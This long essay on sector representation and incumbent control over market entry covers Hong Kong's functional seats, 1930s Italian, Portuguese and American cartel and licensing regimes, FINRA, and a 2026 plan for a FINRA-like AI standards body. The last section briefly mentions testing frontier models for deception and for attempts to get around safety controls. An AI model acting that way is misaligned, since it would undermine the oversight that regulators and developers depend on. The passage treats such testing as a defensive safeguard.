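Supporters of functional seats say that they bring expertise into the legislature. Jamestown Foundation's *Functional Constituencies And Hong Kong's Legco Elections* says this was part of their original purpose but argues that they later came to serve narrow interests. The professional seats did bring in doctors, lawyers and engineers, and the council might otherwise have had fewer of them. But a legislature can question engineers without giving them a vote, and the members studied by Kwok, Chow and Latter were most active where they had the most to gain, so a government that wants their knowledge would have to give less weight to much of their advice.

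The official phrase for sector representation is "balanced participation". Qian Qichen, a former Chinese vice-premier, used it in 2002 to argue for keeping functional elections, and John Lee, the chief executive, used it about the Election Committee in November 2026. Nobody has explained what the balance should be. The finance seat had 128 voters in 2012 and the education seat 92,957, and the South China Morning Post found no link between the size of an electorate and its sector's output, firms or workforce. As in Weimar Germany, somebody had to decide how much weight each sector got, but Hong Kong did not give employers and workers equal representation, and its unions had three of the 30 functional seats.

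The most serious argument in defence of the sector seats is that they supported business confidence. Many investors worried about Hong Kong's future before 1997, and seats for business were one way to reassure them that taxes would stay low, which they did. Wong notes that the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that favours free markets, ranked Hong Kong as the world's freest economy for sixteen consecutive years up to 2010. But that run began in 1995, so it includes the council with mass electorates, and nothing in the ranking suggests that letting bank clerks vote for the finance member deterred investors.

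Functional members did not always defend the free market. Latter found that they tended to demand more government intervention than was traditional in Hong Kong, because each sector wanted help for itself. An established firm may like low taxes and still want protection from competitors.

The functional seats did not bring political calm either. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against a national security bill in July 2003, and the 2019 protests were larger. The seats were only one of the protesters' grievances, and Hong Kong might have had unrest without them.

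### Separating the seats from Beijing

Hong Kong is an imperfect precedent for democracies because China had its own reasons for wanting a compliant legislature. But some of what happened there would probably have happened under any government that used the same rules. Under British rule, five of the 12 functional seats had only one candidate in 1985, as did nine of the 21 older functional seats in 1995.

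Between 1998 and 2020, every functional constituency member served under the same sovereign and the same split voting system. Professions with thousands of individual voters, such as teachers and lawyers, often elected pro-democracy members, while the small corporate constituencies did not. This difference comes from who could vote, although a corporate electorate would not necessarily favour the government everywhere.

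Businesses in Hong Kong had good reason to side with the authorities. Developers needed land from the government, bus companies needed licences, and most large firms wanted access to the mainland market. Webb argued that the authorities therefore had more influence over business voters than over the general public. Wong's *Authoritarian Co-optation in the Age of Globalisation* adds that a government cannot silence investors who leave, so it has to offer them something to stay. Political positions are easy to offer. Narrow electorates and Beijing's control reinforced each other, and no study has measured how much each contributed to the outcome.

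After 2021 the functional seats explain much less about how the council votes. Their share of the council fell from half to a third, but the opposition disappeared because the vetting committee and the Election Committee decide who can stand for any seat. Members can still vote down a government bill. In September 2025 they rejected one on same-sex partnerships by 71 votes to 14, the first government bill to fail in that term, according to The Standard's *LegCo rejects same-sex partnership bill has no effect on rule of law*. The South China Morning Post reported that the council's president, Andrew Leung, admitted that lawmaking had become "boring".

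Beijing also made the functional seats hard to remove. Changing the way the council was elected required the support of two-thirds of its members as well as China's approval. In a council of 60 that meant 40 votes, so 21 of the 30 functional members could have blocked the removal of their own seats. The opposition used the same rule in December 2005 to defeat a plan for five more functional seats and five more geographical ones, partly because the plan would have kept corporate voting. In 2021 China's legislature rewrote the election rules itself, without needing a two-thirds vote in the council.

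## Letting established firms rule on new competitors, as in the 1930s

Hong Kong's sector members could stop the council from asking why officials had refused a licence to a new television company, but the officials made that decision themselves. In the 1930s, three governments gave established firms more influence over whether competitors could enter. Italy required state permission for new factories, Portugal invited existing producers to object to each application, and the United States let industries write their own limits on new plants. Established firms that can control entry have a reason to refuse newcomers even when the economy as a whole would gain from them.

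### Why three firms would refuse a fourth

A model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838 shows why. Several firms make the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose every firm has the same cost per unit, and the price exceeds this cost by 10 − Q, where Q is total output. A firm that makes q units then earns a profit of q(10 − Q), which is highest, given what the others make, when q = 10 − Q. With n firms, each therefore makes 10/(n + 1) units and earns 10/(n + 1) on each, for a total profit of 100/(n + 1)² per firm.

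The table compares three firms with four. "Consumers' gain" is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay, which in this model is Q²/2.

| | Three firms | Four firms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price above cost | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Total output | 7.5 | 8 | +0.5 |
| Profit of each established firm | 6.25 | 4 | −2.25 |
| Profit of the three established firms together | 18.75 | 12 | −6.75 |
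| Newcomer's profit | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Consumers' gain | 28.125 | 32 | +3.875 |
| Total for everyone | 46.875 | 48 | +1.125 |

Admitting the newcomer produces a net gain of 1.125, but each established firm loses 2.25, so all three vote no. The newcomer would earn only 4, too little to compensate them for their combined loss of 6.75. Consumers would gain 3.875, enough to cover the difference, but they have no practical way to pool the money and no vote.

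Established firms have a stronger reason to keep out a good competitor than a mediocre one. Suppose the newcomer can make each unit for 2 less than the others. It would then earn 12.96, and the total for everyone would rise by about 9, eight times the rise in the earlier case, but each established firm would earn only 2.56.

Refusing a newcomer is sometimes right. The table leaves out the cost of building the newcomer's plant. If the plant costs 2, the newcomer will still want to build it because it expects to earn 4, but the economy as a whole loses 0.875, since most of the newcomer's profit would be business taken from the other firms. Governments in the 1930s made a looser version of this argument when they complained of too many factories for too few customers. But the established firms would vote no whether the plant cost nothing or 3, so a government cannot learn from their vote whether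 the plant is worth building. The model also leaves out danger to other people, so this arithmetic cannot settle the worry that AI safety rules will bar rivals.

Price-fixing gives established firms even more to protect. If the three firms agree to produce only as much as a monopolist would, they share a profit of 25, or 8.33 each instead of 6.25. The higher price attracts other firms, and the three must either share the profit with them or keep them out. Portugal and the United States both allowed price-fixing in many industries and limited new plants at about the same time.

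### Italy's corporations

In January 1933 Benito Mussolini's government passed a law that let it require state permission to build or enlarge a factory. Time's *Italy Feeding on Depression* quoted Mussolini's justification that even in a depression some industry always "actually feeds on the crisis". The magazine described the targets as the few Italian capitalists who had found ways to keep making good profits. Competitors would most like to stop efficient firms like these.

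The corporations came afterwards. In May 1933 The Economist's *Italy. The «corporative» state. The Duce's economic powers* reported that Mussolini wanted to form them immediately as organs of the state. He inaugurated all 22 in November 1934 in front of 823 people, according to Press Association's *Corporative State*, and called the occasion probably the most important event in Italian history. Each corporation covered a branch of the economy, such as textiles or grain, and seated equal numbers of employers and workers alongside Fascist Party members. This parity meant little, because the regime had suppressed the free unions and the workers' seats went to officials of the Fascist ones.

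Historians mostly doubt that the corporations had much influence. Madureira (2007), in *Cartelization and Corporatism*, writes that they had "little or no power in practice". Williamson, in *Corporatism and Fascist Italy*, calls the system a "paper empire" in some respects, though also an integral part of the regime. He describes the regime as an uneasy alliance between the Fascists and older elites, including large industry. Big manufacturers with that much influence hardly needed a corporation to reach a minister. The corporations eventually gave opinions on applications for new plants, but the government decided.

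In 1939 the Chamber of Fasces and Corporations replaced the Chamber of Deputies. Since 1929 voters had only been able to accept or reject a single list of candidates. Members of the new chamber got their seats through posts in the party or the corporations, and Mussolini controlled those posts. The chamber formally shared lawmaking with the government, but it had no opposition, and it closed in 1943 after Mussolini fell. Nothing suggests that it kept a competitor out of any market, and the law on new plants predated it by six years.

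### Portugal's chamber and its factory licences

Portugal also had both a sector chamber and entry control, and what each one did is easier to see there. The Corporative Chamber met from 1935 until the 1974 revolution, alongside a National Assembly controlled by the dictatorship of António de Oliveira Salazar and his successor. Its members represented farming, industry, trade, local councils, universities and the Church. They wrote opinions on bills, which the assembly could ignore.

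The chamber discussed factory licensing in general but did not rule on individual applications. *Política económica e modernização industrial no Estado Novo* (Henriques, 2019), a study of fish canning under Salazar, quotes Ruy Ulrich's opinion on the 1937 bill that made licensing permanent. Ulrich justified the bill by the need for a "new economy, more or less directed by the State". In 1955 another member, Correia de Oliveira, analysed the export markets for canned fish and supported a commission to study merging factories. Licensing had begun in 1931, four years before the chamber first met.

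Under licensing, a firm in most industries needed a permit to open, move or alter a factory. Brandao de Brito (1986), in *Condicionamento industrial*, divides the procedure into four stages:

1. The applicant sent a request and a technical description to the Directorate-General of Industrial Services. Officials published a summary in a weekly bulletin and asked for an opinion from the industry's guild, the official association of its employers.
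2. Established firms that expected to lose from the project could object, and the applicant could reply.
3. Officials wrote a technical and economic study and proposed a decision.
4. The director-general and then the economy minister decided. An applicant who lost could appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court.

Established firms therefore had two chances to oppose a newcomer, through their guild and individually, but they had no vote. The process had no separate stage for consumers.

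Brandao de Brito followed one application from start to finish. A company called MABOR had held a ten-year exclusive licence to make tyres since 1940, which the government could renew. In November 1952 some tyre importers applied to build a second factory, called Alter. They said a tyre factory took at least three years to plan and build, so they needed to start early to be ready when the exclusive period ended. MABOR replied that merely considering the request would disturb its rights. The rubber guild also objected, and added that the government should consult the existing rubber factories before licensing any more tyre makers.

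Officials refused the application, partly because MABOR was using less than a third of its capacity. They took this as a sign that the market was too small, but MABOR had blamed competition from imported tyres, which had about 30% of the market. Some buyers of imported tyres might have bought a better Portuguese tyre.

The importers applied again in 1955, as did the American tyre company Firestone and two Portuguese groups. The government decided to allow one new factory and urged the four applicants to combine their bids. Talks failed over how much of the company Firestone would control. Firestone later softened its terms in a letter that the importers never saw. In December 1957 the government licensed Firestone together with one of the Portuguese groups, citing the benefits of some competition in quality and price, an argument the importers had also made. The court rejected the importers'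 appeals in July 1961, nearly nine years after they first applied.

MABOR eventually lost its monopoly, although the director-general had advised refusing every applicant for some years more, so MABOR's objections did not amount to a veto. But they probably delayed its first competitor, and the importers spent years arguing instead of building.

Henriques reports that, across all industries, licensing covered about 60% of firms and half of employment. Between 1948 and 1965 officials refused more than half of the applications for new plants but approved 80% of those to change existing ones. One likely reason is that established firms could trade favours. A canner who let a neighbour install a machine this year might need the neighbour's support next year, while a newcomer had nothing to offer. The refusal rate also understates the effect, because some people don't apply when they expect to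 be refused.

### Who kept newcomers out of fish canning

Canned sardines were one of Portugal's main exports, and the canners themselves had asked for restrictions. According to Madureira, they expanded their capacity by a third in the 1920s while foreign demand stayed flat, and then proposed compulsory cartels to the government. Salazar, then finance minister, and Sebastião Ramires, a leader of the producers' association, each travelled separately down the coast to survey the industry. After becoming prime minister in 1932, Salazar made Ramires minister of trade and industry. A decree that August kept an existing ban on new canneries and also banned nearly every change to the old ones, though later governments relaxed it.

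Canners also needed tinplate, all of which was imported. Their official consortium bought it in bulk and divided it among factories in proportion to their output in 1930–32, so a factory that had not existed in those years had no automatic claim to a share.

Henriques examined 27 applications to the canners' guild in the eastern Algarve between 1936 and 1974. The guild supported 13 and opposed 14. All but one of the applications it opposed were for new plants, a category that includes reopening an old factory or starting a new line of products. This matches what the Cournot model predicts, though it covers only one guild in one region.

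The guild's opinion then went to the Portuguese Institute of Canned Fish, a state body that was supposed to supervise the guilds. Its engineers often favoured freer rules, and one of their directors wanted to let factories install sealing machines without restriction. But manufacturers who led the guilds also sat on the institute's General Council, which gave the final opinion to the ministry. Henriques found that the engineers knew the council's views and sometimes avoided contradicting them. In 30 cases involving the largest canning company, the minister's decision differed from the institute's opinion only once.

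When Massó, a large Spanish canning firm, tried to buy two factories near Porto early in the Second World War, the manufacturers on the council all opposed the purchase. They argued that Massó's modern machinery would have grave social consequences, and that the firm would sell Portuguese sardines cheaply abroad and cover the losses with its sales in Spain. They also warned that its profits and standing would quickly win it the most important posts in the corporative organisation. The government refused the purchase. Members of such a council benefit more from their seats if they can also decide which firms might compete with them for those seats.

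Small firms also had trouble getting permission. A company in Murtosa, on the coast south of Porto, had a licence to can fish in a vinegar marinade. In 1944 it asked to use olive oil and sauces as well, and the minister refused after the northern guild objected. It asked again in 1960, when eels had become scarce, and was refused. It got permission in 1974, when licensing ended.

Licensing also served other purposes, such as keeping jobs and limiting foreign ownership. In one case the guild agreed to let a man buy two factories only if his company changed its deed to bar its largest partner's husband from becoming a partner if she married a foreigner. Officials often required firms that bought new machines to keep the same number of permanent workers. A government with these aims might have refused some newcomers even if the guilds had said nothing.

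Henriques also argues that licensing did not stop the industry from growing. Exports of sardines in oil or sauce rose from about 36,000 tonnes a year in 1938–40 to 55,000 in 1964, and the number of sealing machines rose from 726 to 1,167, while the number of factories fell only from 171 to 163. Established firms could modernise gradually, but with one exception, officials refused to license new fish-freezing plants until at least 1970. The canners therefore faced less competition for fresh fish, but Portugal missed the growth in frozen food that Spain's government encouraged. When sardines became scarce in the late 1960s, the canners had few new products to sell instead, and 15 firms closed in one port between 1970 and 1973.

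### The American recovery codes

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 suspended antitrust law for industries that adopted "codes of fair competition". An industry's firms drafted a code, usually through their trade association, and negotiated it with the new National Recovery Administration (NRA). President Franklin Roosevelt approved it if the industry raised wages and accepted collective bargaining. By 1934 codes covered more than 500 industries and nearly 80% of private jobs outside farming, according to *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (Cole and Ohanian, 2004).

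A committee called a code authority ran each code. North Carolina History Project's *National Recovery Administration* says that business leaders dominated these committees and that labour representatives were rare. The International Labour Office, in a report reprinting several codes, singled out the coat and suit code as remarkable for giving trade unionists places. Consumers had even fewer representatives than labour. In steel, the board of the industry's trade association was the code authority, and firms had votes in proportion to their sales, so the largest companies could outvote the rest.

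Minimum prices were the most common restriction, but some codes also limited new capacity. The steel code stopped firms from starting new blast furnaces or steelmaking plants while existing capacity was idle. The ice code required anyone who wanted to add capacity to show that the public needed it. Oklahoma had passed a similar law, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1932 after an established ice company sued to stop a man called Liebmann from opening a plant without a licence. A year later, a code that the ice industry had helped to write applied a similar rule to the whole country.

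Minimum prices could also keep small firms out. A small manufacturer often had higher costs or a less familiar name than a large one and could only win customers by charging less, but codes commonly set the minimum near what larger firms charged. Some codes used an "open-price" system, which required a firm to announce a price cut and then wait while its competitors tried to dissuade it. In April 1934 a New Jersey court fined a tailor, Jacob Maged, $100 and sentenced him to thirty days in jail, of which he served three, for pressing a suit for 35 cents instead of the minimum 40.

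After complaints in the Senate, Roosevelt set up a National Recovery Review Board in March 1934 to find out whether the codes promoted monopolies or oppressed small firms. The famous lawyer Clarence Darrow chaired it. *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board* (Hannon, 2010) describes how Hugh Johnson, the head of the NRA, offered Darrow his own staff and expected the board to report to him, saying, "I am the big cheese here." Darrow declined the staff and persuaded Roosevelt to have the board report directly to the president.

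In under four months, the board held 57 public hearings, reviewed 3,375 complaints and investigated 34 of the codes. It concluded that large companies dominated the codes and that the codes encouraged monopoly and hurt small firms. It was harshest about the film industry, where it found small businesses "cruelly oppressed".

The board's work had weaknesses. One member, the banker John Sinclair, resigned and complained that the board had no professional researchers and had mostly heard one side. People with grievances are more likely to come to a hearing, so the 3,375 complaints are good evidence of how the codes could hurt small firms but poor evidence of how many they hurt. Darrow also signed a separate report calling for socialised ownership, which made it easy for Johnson to dismiss everything else. But Johnson had an interest in the outcome, and Roosevelt held back the board's first report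 for 17 days while the NRA prepared a reply.

The Act contained safeguards against these abuses. According to the Supreme Court ruling on FindLaw, the president could approve a code only if the associations proposing it were "truly representative" and did not unfairly restrict membership. He also had to find that the code was not designed to promote monopolies or to "eliminate or oppress small enterprises". The tests were sensible, but the NRA had to apply them to 546 codes in less than two years, and it wanted the codes to succeed. Roosevelt asked an outside body to check the results only after the codes were in force.

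The Schechter brothers, who ran a slaughterhouse in Brooklyn, had been convicted of breaking the live poultry code, including by selling an unfit chicken. On 27 May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned their convictions. It held that Congress had no power to regulate the brothers' local sales and had given the president lawmaking power without adequate standards. The government had pointed to the industry's part in writing the codes. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered that giving trade associations the power to make laws was "unknown to our law", an objection that applied whether or not they used the power well.

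The codes were close to expiring anyway, because Congress had passed the Act for only two years and was still arguing over a renewal when the court ruled. But informal collusion continued. Cole and Ohanian describe how the interior department received identical bids from steel companies 257 times in the year after the ruling. The bids were 50% above foreign prices, so the department ordered German steel, but Roosevelt cancelled the contract under pressure from both the steel association and the steel union. Equal representation for employers and workers would not have protected the buyers, because the two sides agreed on this question.

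### Effects on prices and output

*Política industrial do Estado Novo* (Confraria 1991) gives the plainest evidence on prices. Portugal's five makers of window glass formed a cartel in 1931, and by early 1934 the price had doubled from its 1929 level of 2 escudos a kilogram to 4, and sometimes reached 6. In 1936, after the cartel had collapsed, several of the firms considered 2 to 2.50 escudos enough to make a profit. They were competing by then, so they had less reason to overstate their costs.

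In the bottle industry, another cartel raised prices, and its customers, the drinks companies, supported reopening a closed factory. Officials refused because they thought the new prices were reasonable. This is about as close as any case in the Portuguese records to a direct test of whether officials would let in a competitor, because the customers themselves had found one and asked for it.

Officials defended the cartels by saying that competition could ruin an industry. Confraria accepts that this may have happened in window glass, where factories used only a quarter of their capacity in 1934, and in canned fish. But the argument makes little sense for cement, where demand grew by more than 10% a year for much of the 1930s, yet companies cooperated until the late 1960s. He points out that a government able to refuse new factories could prevent excess capacity without also letting firms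 fix prices.

Cole and Ohanian report that US output per adult was 39% below its long-run trend in 1933 and still 27% below it in 1939, although the money supply and productivity had recovered. They modeled the effect on the whole economy of letting firms collude if they paid high wages, and found that this policy explained about 60% of the gap between actual and trend output.

The 60% figure also covers the years after 1935, when Roosevelt's government strengthened unions and brought few antitrust cases, though it is often treated as the effect of the codes alone. In the model, most of the damage comes from linking collusion to high wages, so the figure doesn't measure the harm from letting established firms refuse newcomers.

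Eggertsson (2012), in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that a policy that raises prices can help when interest rates are already at zero and prices are falling, because people who expect prices to rise have less reason to postpone spending, and borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms. This may have been true in 1933 even though the same policy would be harmful in ordinary times. Papadimitriou and Hannsgen, in *The New New Deal Fracas*, also doubt that the Act did much to prolong the Depression. The economist Scott Sumner, in *Another misleading argument by Cole and Ohanian*, a post on the blog TheMoneyIllusion, agrees that the codes cut short a promising recovery after July 1933 but thinks Cole and Ohanian are wrong to dismiss weak demand.

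Studies of individual factories avoid much of this dispute. Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, looked at American cement plants between 1929 and 1935. If plants compete, a plant can charge more when its nearest rival's costs rise. They found this link before the Act but not after it, which suggests that the plants had stopped competing.

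Vickers and Ziebarth then studied macaroni makers in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* (2014). Prices became more alike and responded less to changes in cost, as one would expect from collusion. But the gap between price and cost did not widen, which suggests that colluding firms do not always make more money.

One reason is that many firms cheated. Shops and factories that obeyed their code could display a Blue Eagle emblem, and the public was supposed to boycott the others. *An anatomy of a cartel*, which tests its explanation against industry data on output and wages, argues that firms obeyed at first because they overestimated the risk of punishment, and stopped in 1934 when they learned how small it was. A Portuguese canner could also cheat on a minimum price, by using cheaper oil, but an unlicensed factory is much harder to hide. Entry control is therefore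 easier to enforce than price-fixing and can last longer.

None of these studies counts the firms that the American codes kept out. Portugal's refusal rates are better evidence on entry, but they do not show how many of the refused factories would have survived.

### How far the dictatorships are a guide

Established firms lose money to newcomers under any form of government, and the democratic United States had limits on new steel and ice plants within months of suspending its antitrust law. In *The Impact of Cartelization, Money, and Productivity Shocks*, Cole and Ohanian compared several countries and concluded that cartel policies explained most of the Depression in the United States and Australia as well as in Germany and Italy. They found little effect in countries that did not adopt such policies. But they inferred the strength of cartel policy from the gap between actual wages and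 the wages workers would have accepted, and other things can widen that gap.

The licensing of new plants matters much more to this comparison than the chambers do. Italy's chambers came after its law on new plants, Portugal's only commented on licensing, and the United States limited new plants without any sector chamber. We can learn little from the Italian and Portuguese chambers about what a similar body would do under free elections, because dictators had chosen or approved most of their members. But a Portuguese canner who objected to a new factory behaved much as a canner anywhere would.

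The American and Portuguese systems differed mainly in how hard they were to get rid of. The American codes lasted less than two years. Small firms complained to senators, a review board published its criticism, and a court settled the matter by ruling against the president. Portugal's licensing lasted 43 years, though a 1965 law cut it back. The Supreme Administrative Court heard the tyre importers' appeals, but said its procedure did not allow the evidence needed to resolve their claims of factual error.

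Democracies can still keep controls on new competitors for a long time. In 1938 the US Congress gave a federal board power over which airlines could fly between states. The existing airlines kept their routes and could oppose any newcomer at a hearing. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled services, and it granted none. No airline had a seat on the board, but the airlines' right to object, together with officials' concern for the health of the industry, was enough to keep these companies out.

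Congress ended the board's control over entry in 1978, after 40 years. One of the most persuasive arguments for ending it was that airlines flying only within California or Texas, which the board did not regulate, charged much lower fares on similar routes. In 1942 some Portuguese canners had similarly warned that licensing would soon let Morocco's fast-growing industry overtake theirs, and it did. But censors cut criticism of licensing from the press, so the public had less chance to hear about the comparison.

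## Self-regulation under a public supervisor, and the planned AI standards body

In 1935 the Supreme Court ended the American recovery codes, including the one for investment bankers. The bankers kept their code committee going as a voluntary association, and in 1938 Congress gave such associations a legal basis and put them under a public agency. Their successor is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one, but without a public agency above it.

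### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. The Maloney Act of 1938 let securities dealers form such associations and register them with the SEC. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC at the time, wanted the industry to do most of the policing while the government stood ready to step in. The dealers registered an association in 1939, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA. Federal law now requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong.

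FINRA's board votes on a new rule and files it with the SEC, which publishes most proposals for comment before deciding. The SEC approves a rule only if it fits federal securities law, which bars FINRA from discriminating unfairly between firms or burdening competition without good reason. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, adds that the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules itself, though it rarely does.

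A firm accused of breaking a rule goes before a FINRA hearing panel. It can appeal to a FINRA council whose members are mostly from outside the industry, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty but cannot increase it.

FINRA must also approve new brokerages before they open and existing ones before a major expansion. Its staff normally have 180 days to judge an application against published standards on matters such as capital and past misconduct, and a refused applicant can appeal as far as the SEC. Unlike Portuguese canners, who could object to a new cannery, American brokers have no formal say over a new brokerage, and the staff who decide don't lose money when one opens.

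Members pay for all this through fees, most of which rise with a firm's revenue, staff or trading. The board has a public majority, with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Small firms, with up to 150 registered brokers, elect three of the industry governors. Mid-size firms elect one, and large firms, with 500 brokers or more, elect three. The board appoints the other three from particular kinds of business, such as insurance. About nine in ten members are small firms, but the large firms employ most of the brokers, so giving each group three seats is a compromise between counting firms and counting brokers.

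Small firms had more power before the merger, when every firm had one vote for each elected seat and the small ones could outvote the rest. The association offered each member $35,000 if the members approved the new structure, and they did. A small firm then sued, alleging that the association had misled members about how much it could have paid them, and lost because the courts held that the association was immune. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a group that fights federal agencies in court, points out that FINRA has a government body's immunity from lawsuits but does not have to meet the constitutional standards that a government body would.

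### FINRA's record

Critics usually complain that FINRA goes easy on big firms. Kahn (2026) gives several examples in *A FINRA for AI?*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying.

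FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG worked from public records, and the rule gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff. Some of the 13 may therefore have had a valid reason not to be labeled, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

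The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined a decade of FINRA's records on financial advisers. About 7% of the advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of these found another in the industry within a year. This is stronger evidence than the complaints, but it reflects on the firms that rehired the advisers as well as on FINRA, whose public database made the study possible.

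A government regulator would not necessarily be tougher than a self-regulatory body, since large firms have better lawyers in either setting. The law professor Stavros Gadinis studied SEC cases against brokers and found that large firms and their employees got lighter penalties than small firms for similar violations.

Small brokers tend to complain that FINRA is too hard on them. Its membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,400 by 2023. The cost of its rules probably contributed, but so did the 2008 financial crisis, mergers, and firms moving into investment advice, which FINRA does not regulate. In a 2015 paper, Hester Peirce, later an SEC commissioner, argued that FINRA was no longer really a self-regulator. If she was right, that is partly to FINRA's credit, because a regulator whose members resent it is less likely to be serving their interests.

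### Why competitors need a supervisor

In a case about North Carolina's dental board, the US Supreme Court set out what must happen when firms regulate their own rivals. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s, salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 official letters telling the whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and urged malls not to rent space to the whiteners, who then gave up the business.

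The Federal Trade Commission called this an illegal agreement among competitors. The board replied that it was a state agency and that antitrust law does not restrain the states. In February 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board, six to three. It held that a regulatory body controlled by active participants in the market it regulates is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of particular decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not participate in the same market. It is not enough for the state to have the power to intervene if it does not use it.

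FINRA relies on a different doctrine because its supervisor is federal. When the SEC actively oversees brokers' conduct, securities law can displace antitrust law. But both doctrines protect the regulated firms only because an official checks their decisions.

A private standards body without a supervisor has no such protection. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code, which many states and cities adopted as law. The proposal to allow it failed, 394 votes to 390. The recruits broke none of the association's rules, but in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a jury's antitrust verdict for a plastic conduit maker. AI developers writing common safety standards would run the same risk if a rival could show that they had rigged the standards. *Governing AI Without Agencies*,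 a law article sympathetic to self-regulation, treats antitrust as the central limit on what an industry body can do.

### Giving public power to a private body

A supervisor also matters for constitutional reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) sets out the rule that the federal government may not give a private body governmental power without supervising it. The rule goes back to the 1930s, when the Supreme Court, in *Schechter Poultry*, condemned letting trade associations write laws.

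Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, used the private nondelegation doctrine to challenge FINRA. FINRA had accused it of charging customers excessive fees, ordered it to stop, and then began a fast-track proceeding to expel it for disobeying. An expelled broker must close at once, so an appeal to the SEC could come too late to save it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was narrow and let the proceeding continue, though one of the three judges would have accepted more of Alpine's challenge, according to Libertarian Guide's *DC Circuit Finds Some FINRA Authority Violates Private Nondelegation Doctrine*.

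Horse racing shows that the wording of a supervisor's powers can matter. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety and doping rules for the sport. An appeals court struck this down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject the rules but not change them. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In *Bill Walmsley v. FTC*, another appeals court refused to block the amended law. Courts disagreed about the authority's enforcement powers, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent several of the cases back for reconsideration.

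*Between Contract and Command*, a 2026 law review article, defends FINRA by arguing that critics treat it as an agency and ignore that its members agree to its rules by contract. Brokers must agree to those rules to stay in business, however, which weakens the argument. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market law firm, raises constitutional objections to copying FINRA for AI. Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute (2026), is more hopeful about the model but emphasizes SEC oversight, which was at issue in Alpine. FINRA could discipline and even expel members because the SEC kept authority over consequential decisions. Frazier suggests independent technical bodies that would write tests for AI models, perhaps for specific dangers such as cyberattacks and not for every model.

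An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have a power much like expulsion. Under these rulings, a public official would need to be able to review a refusal before it put a developer out of business.

### Hassabis's plan

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI, "much like" FINRA and under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run. In an interview for the Axios article *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he described a board with an independent majority, on which winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, would sit alongside people from industry and government. He wanted the body running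 before the end of the year.

Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need a lot of computing power and expensive staff. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a passing mark, and update both regularly. A model that reached the mark would count as frontier-class wherever it came from, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". All other models would be exempt.

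Frontier labs would at first share each model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The standards body would test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. It could also test for deception and attempts to get around safety controls. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the procedure was shown to work, frontier models would have to pass the tests before they could be sold in the United States.

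The essay does not specify who would decide that the procedure had proved effective. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a clear and precise roadmap for making the system compulsory. Without one, the firms on the board would have some say over when the tests became mandatory for them.

Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks grew serious enough. Under antitrust law, competitors who agree to slow down look much like a cartel restricting output, even if their aim is everyone's safety. To use this power, the body would need a statute, a supervisor who ordered the slowdown, or preferably both.

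The plan was popular with the industry. Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and an opponent of licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a similar plan, under which the regulator would report to the SEC. Bessent's plan would have given both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards, since banks worry about AI-assisted hacking.

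The timing explains some of the enthusiasm. In June the government had used export controls to make Anthropic disable its two best models, then pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Neither company had any rules to appeal to. Even a strict regulator with written tests and a 30-day limit would have been an improvement for them.

### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for binding regulation by an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models. Under the Hassabis plan, developers would help to govern the body that tests them, whereas an agency like the FAA would give them no seats. Developers would apply to its officials for approval and could sue if they disagreed with a decision.

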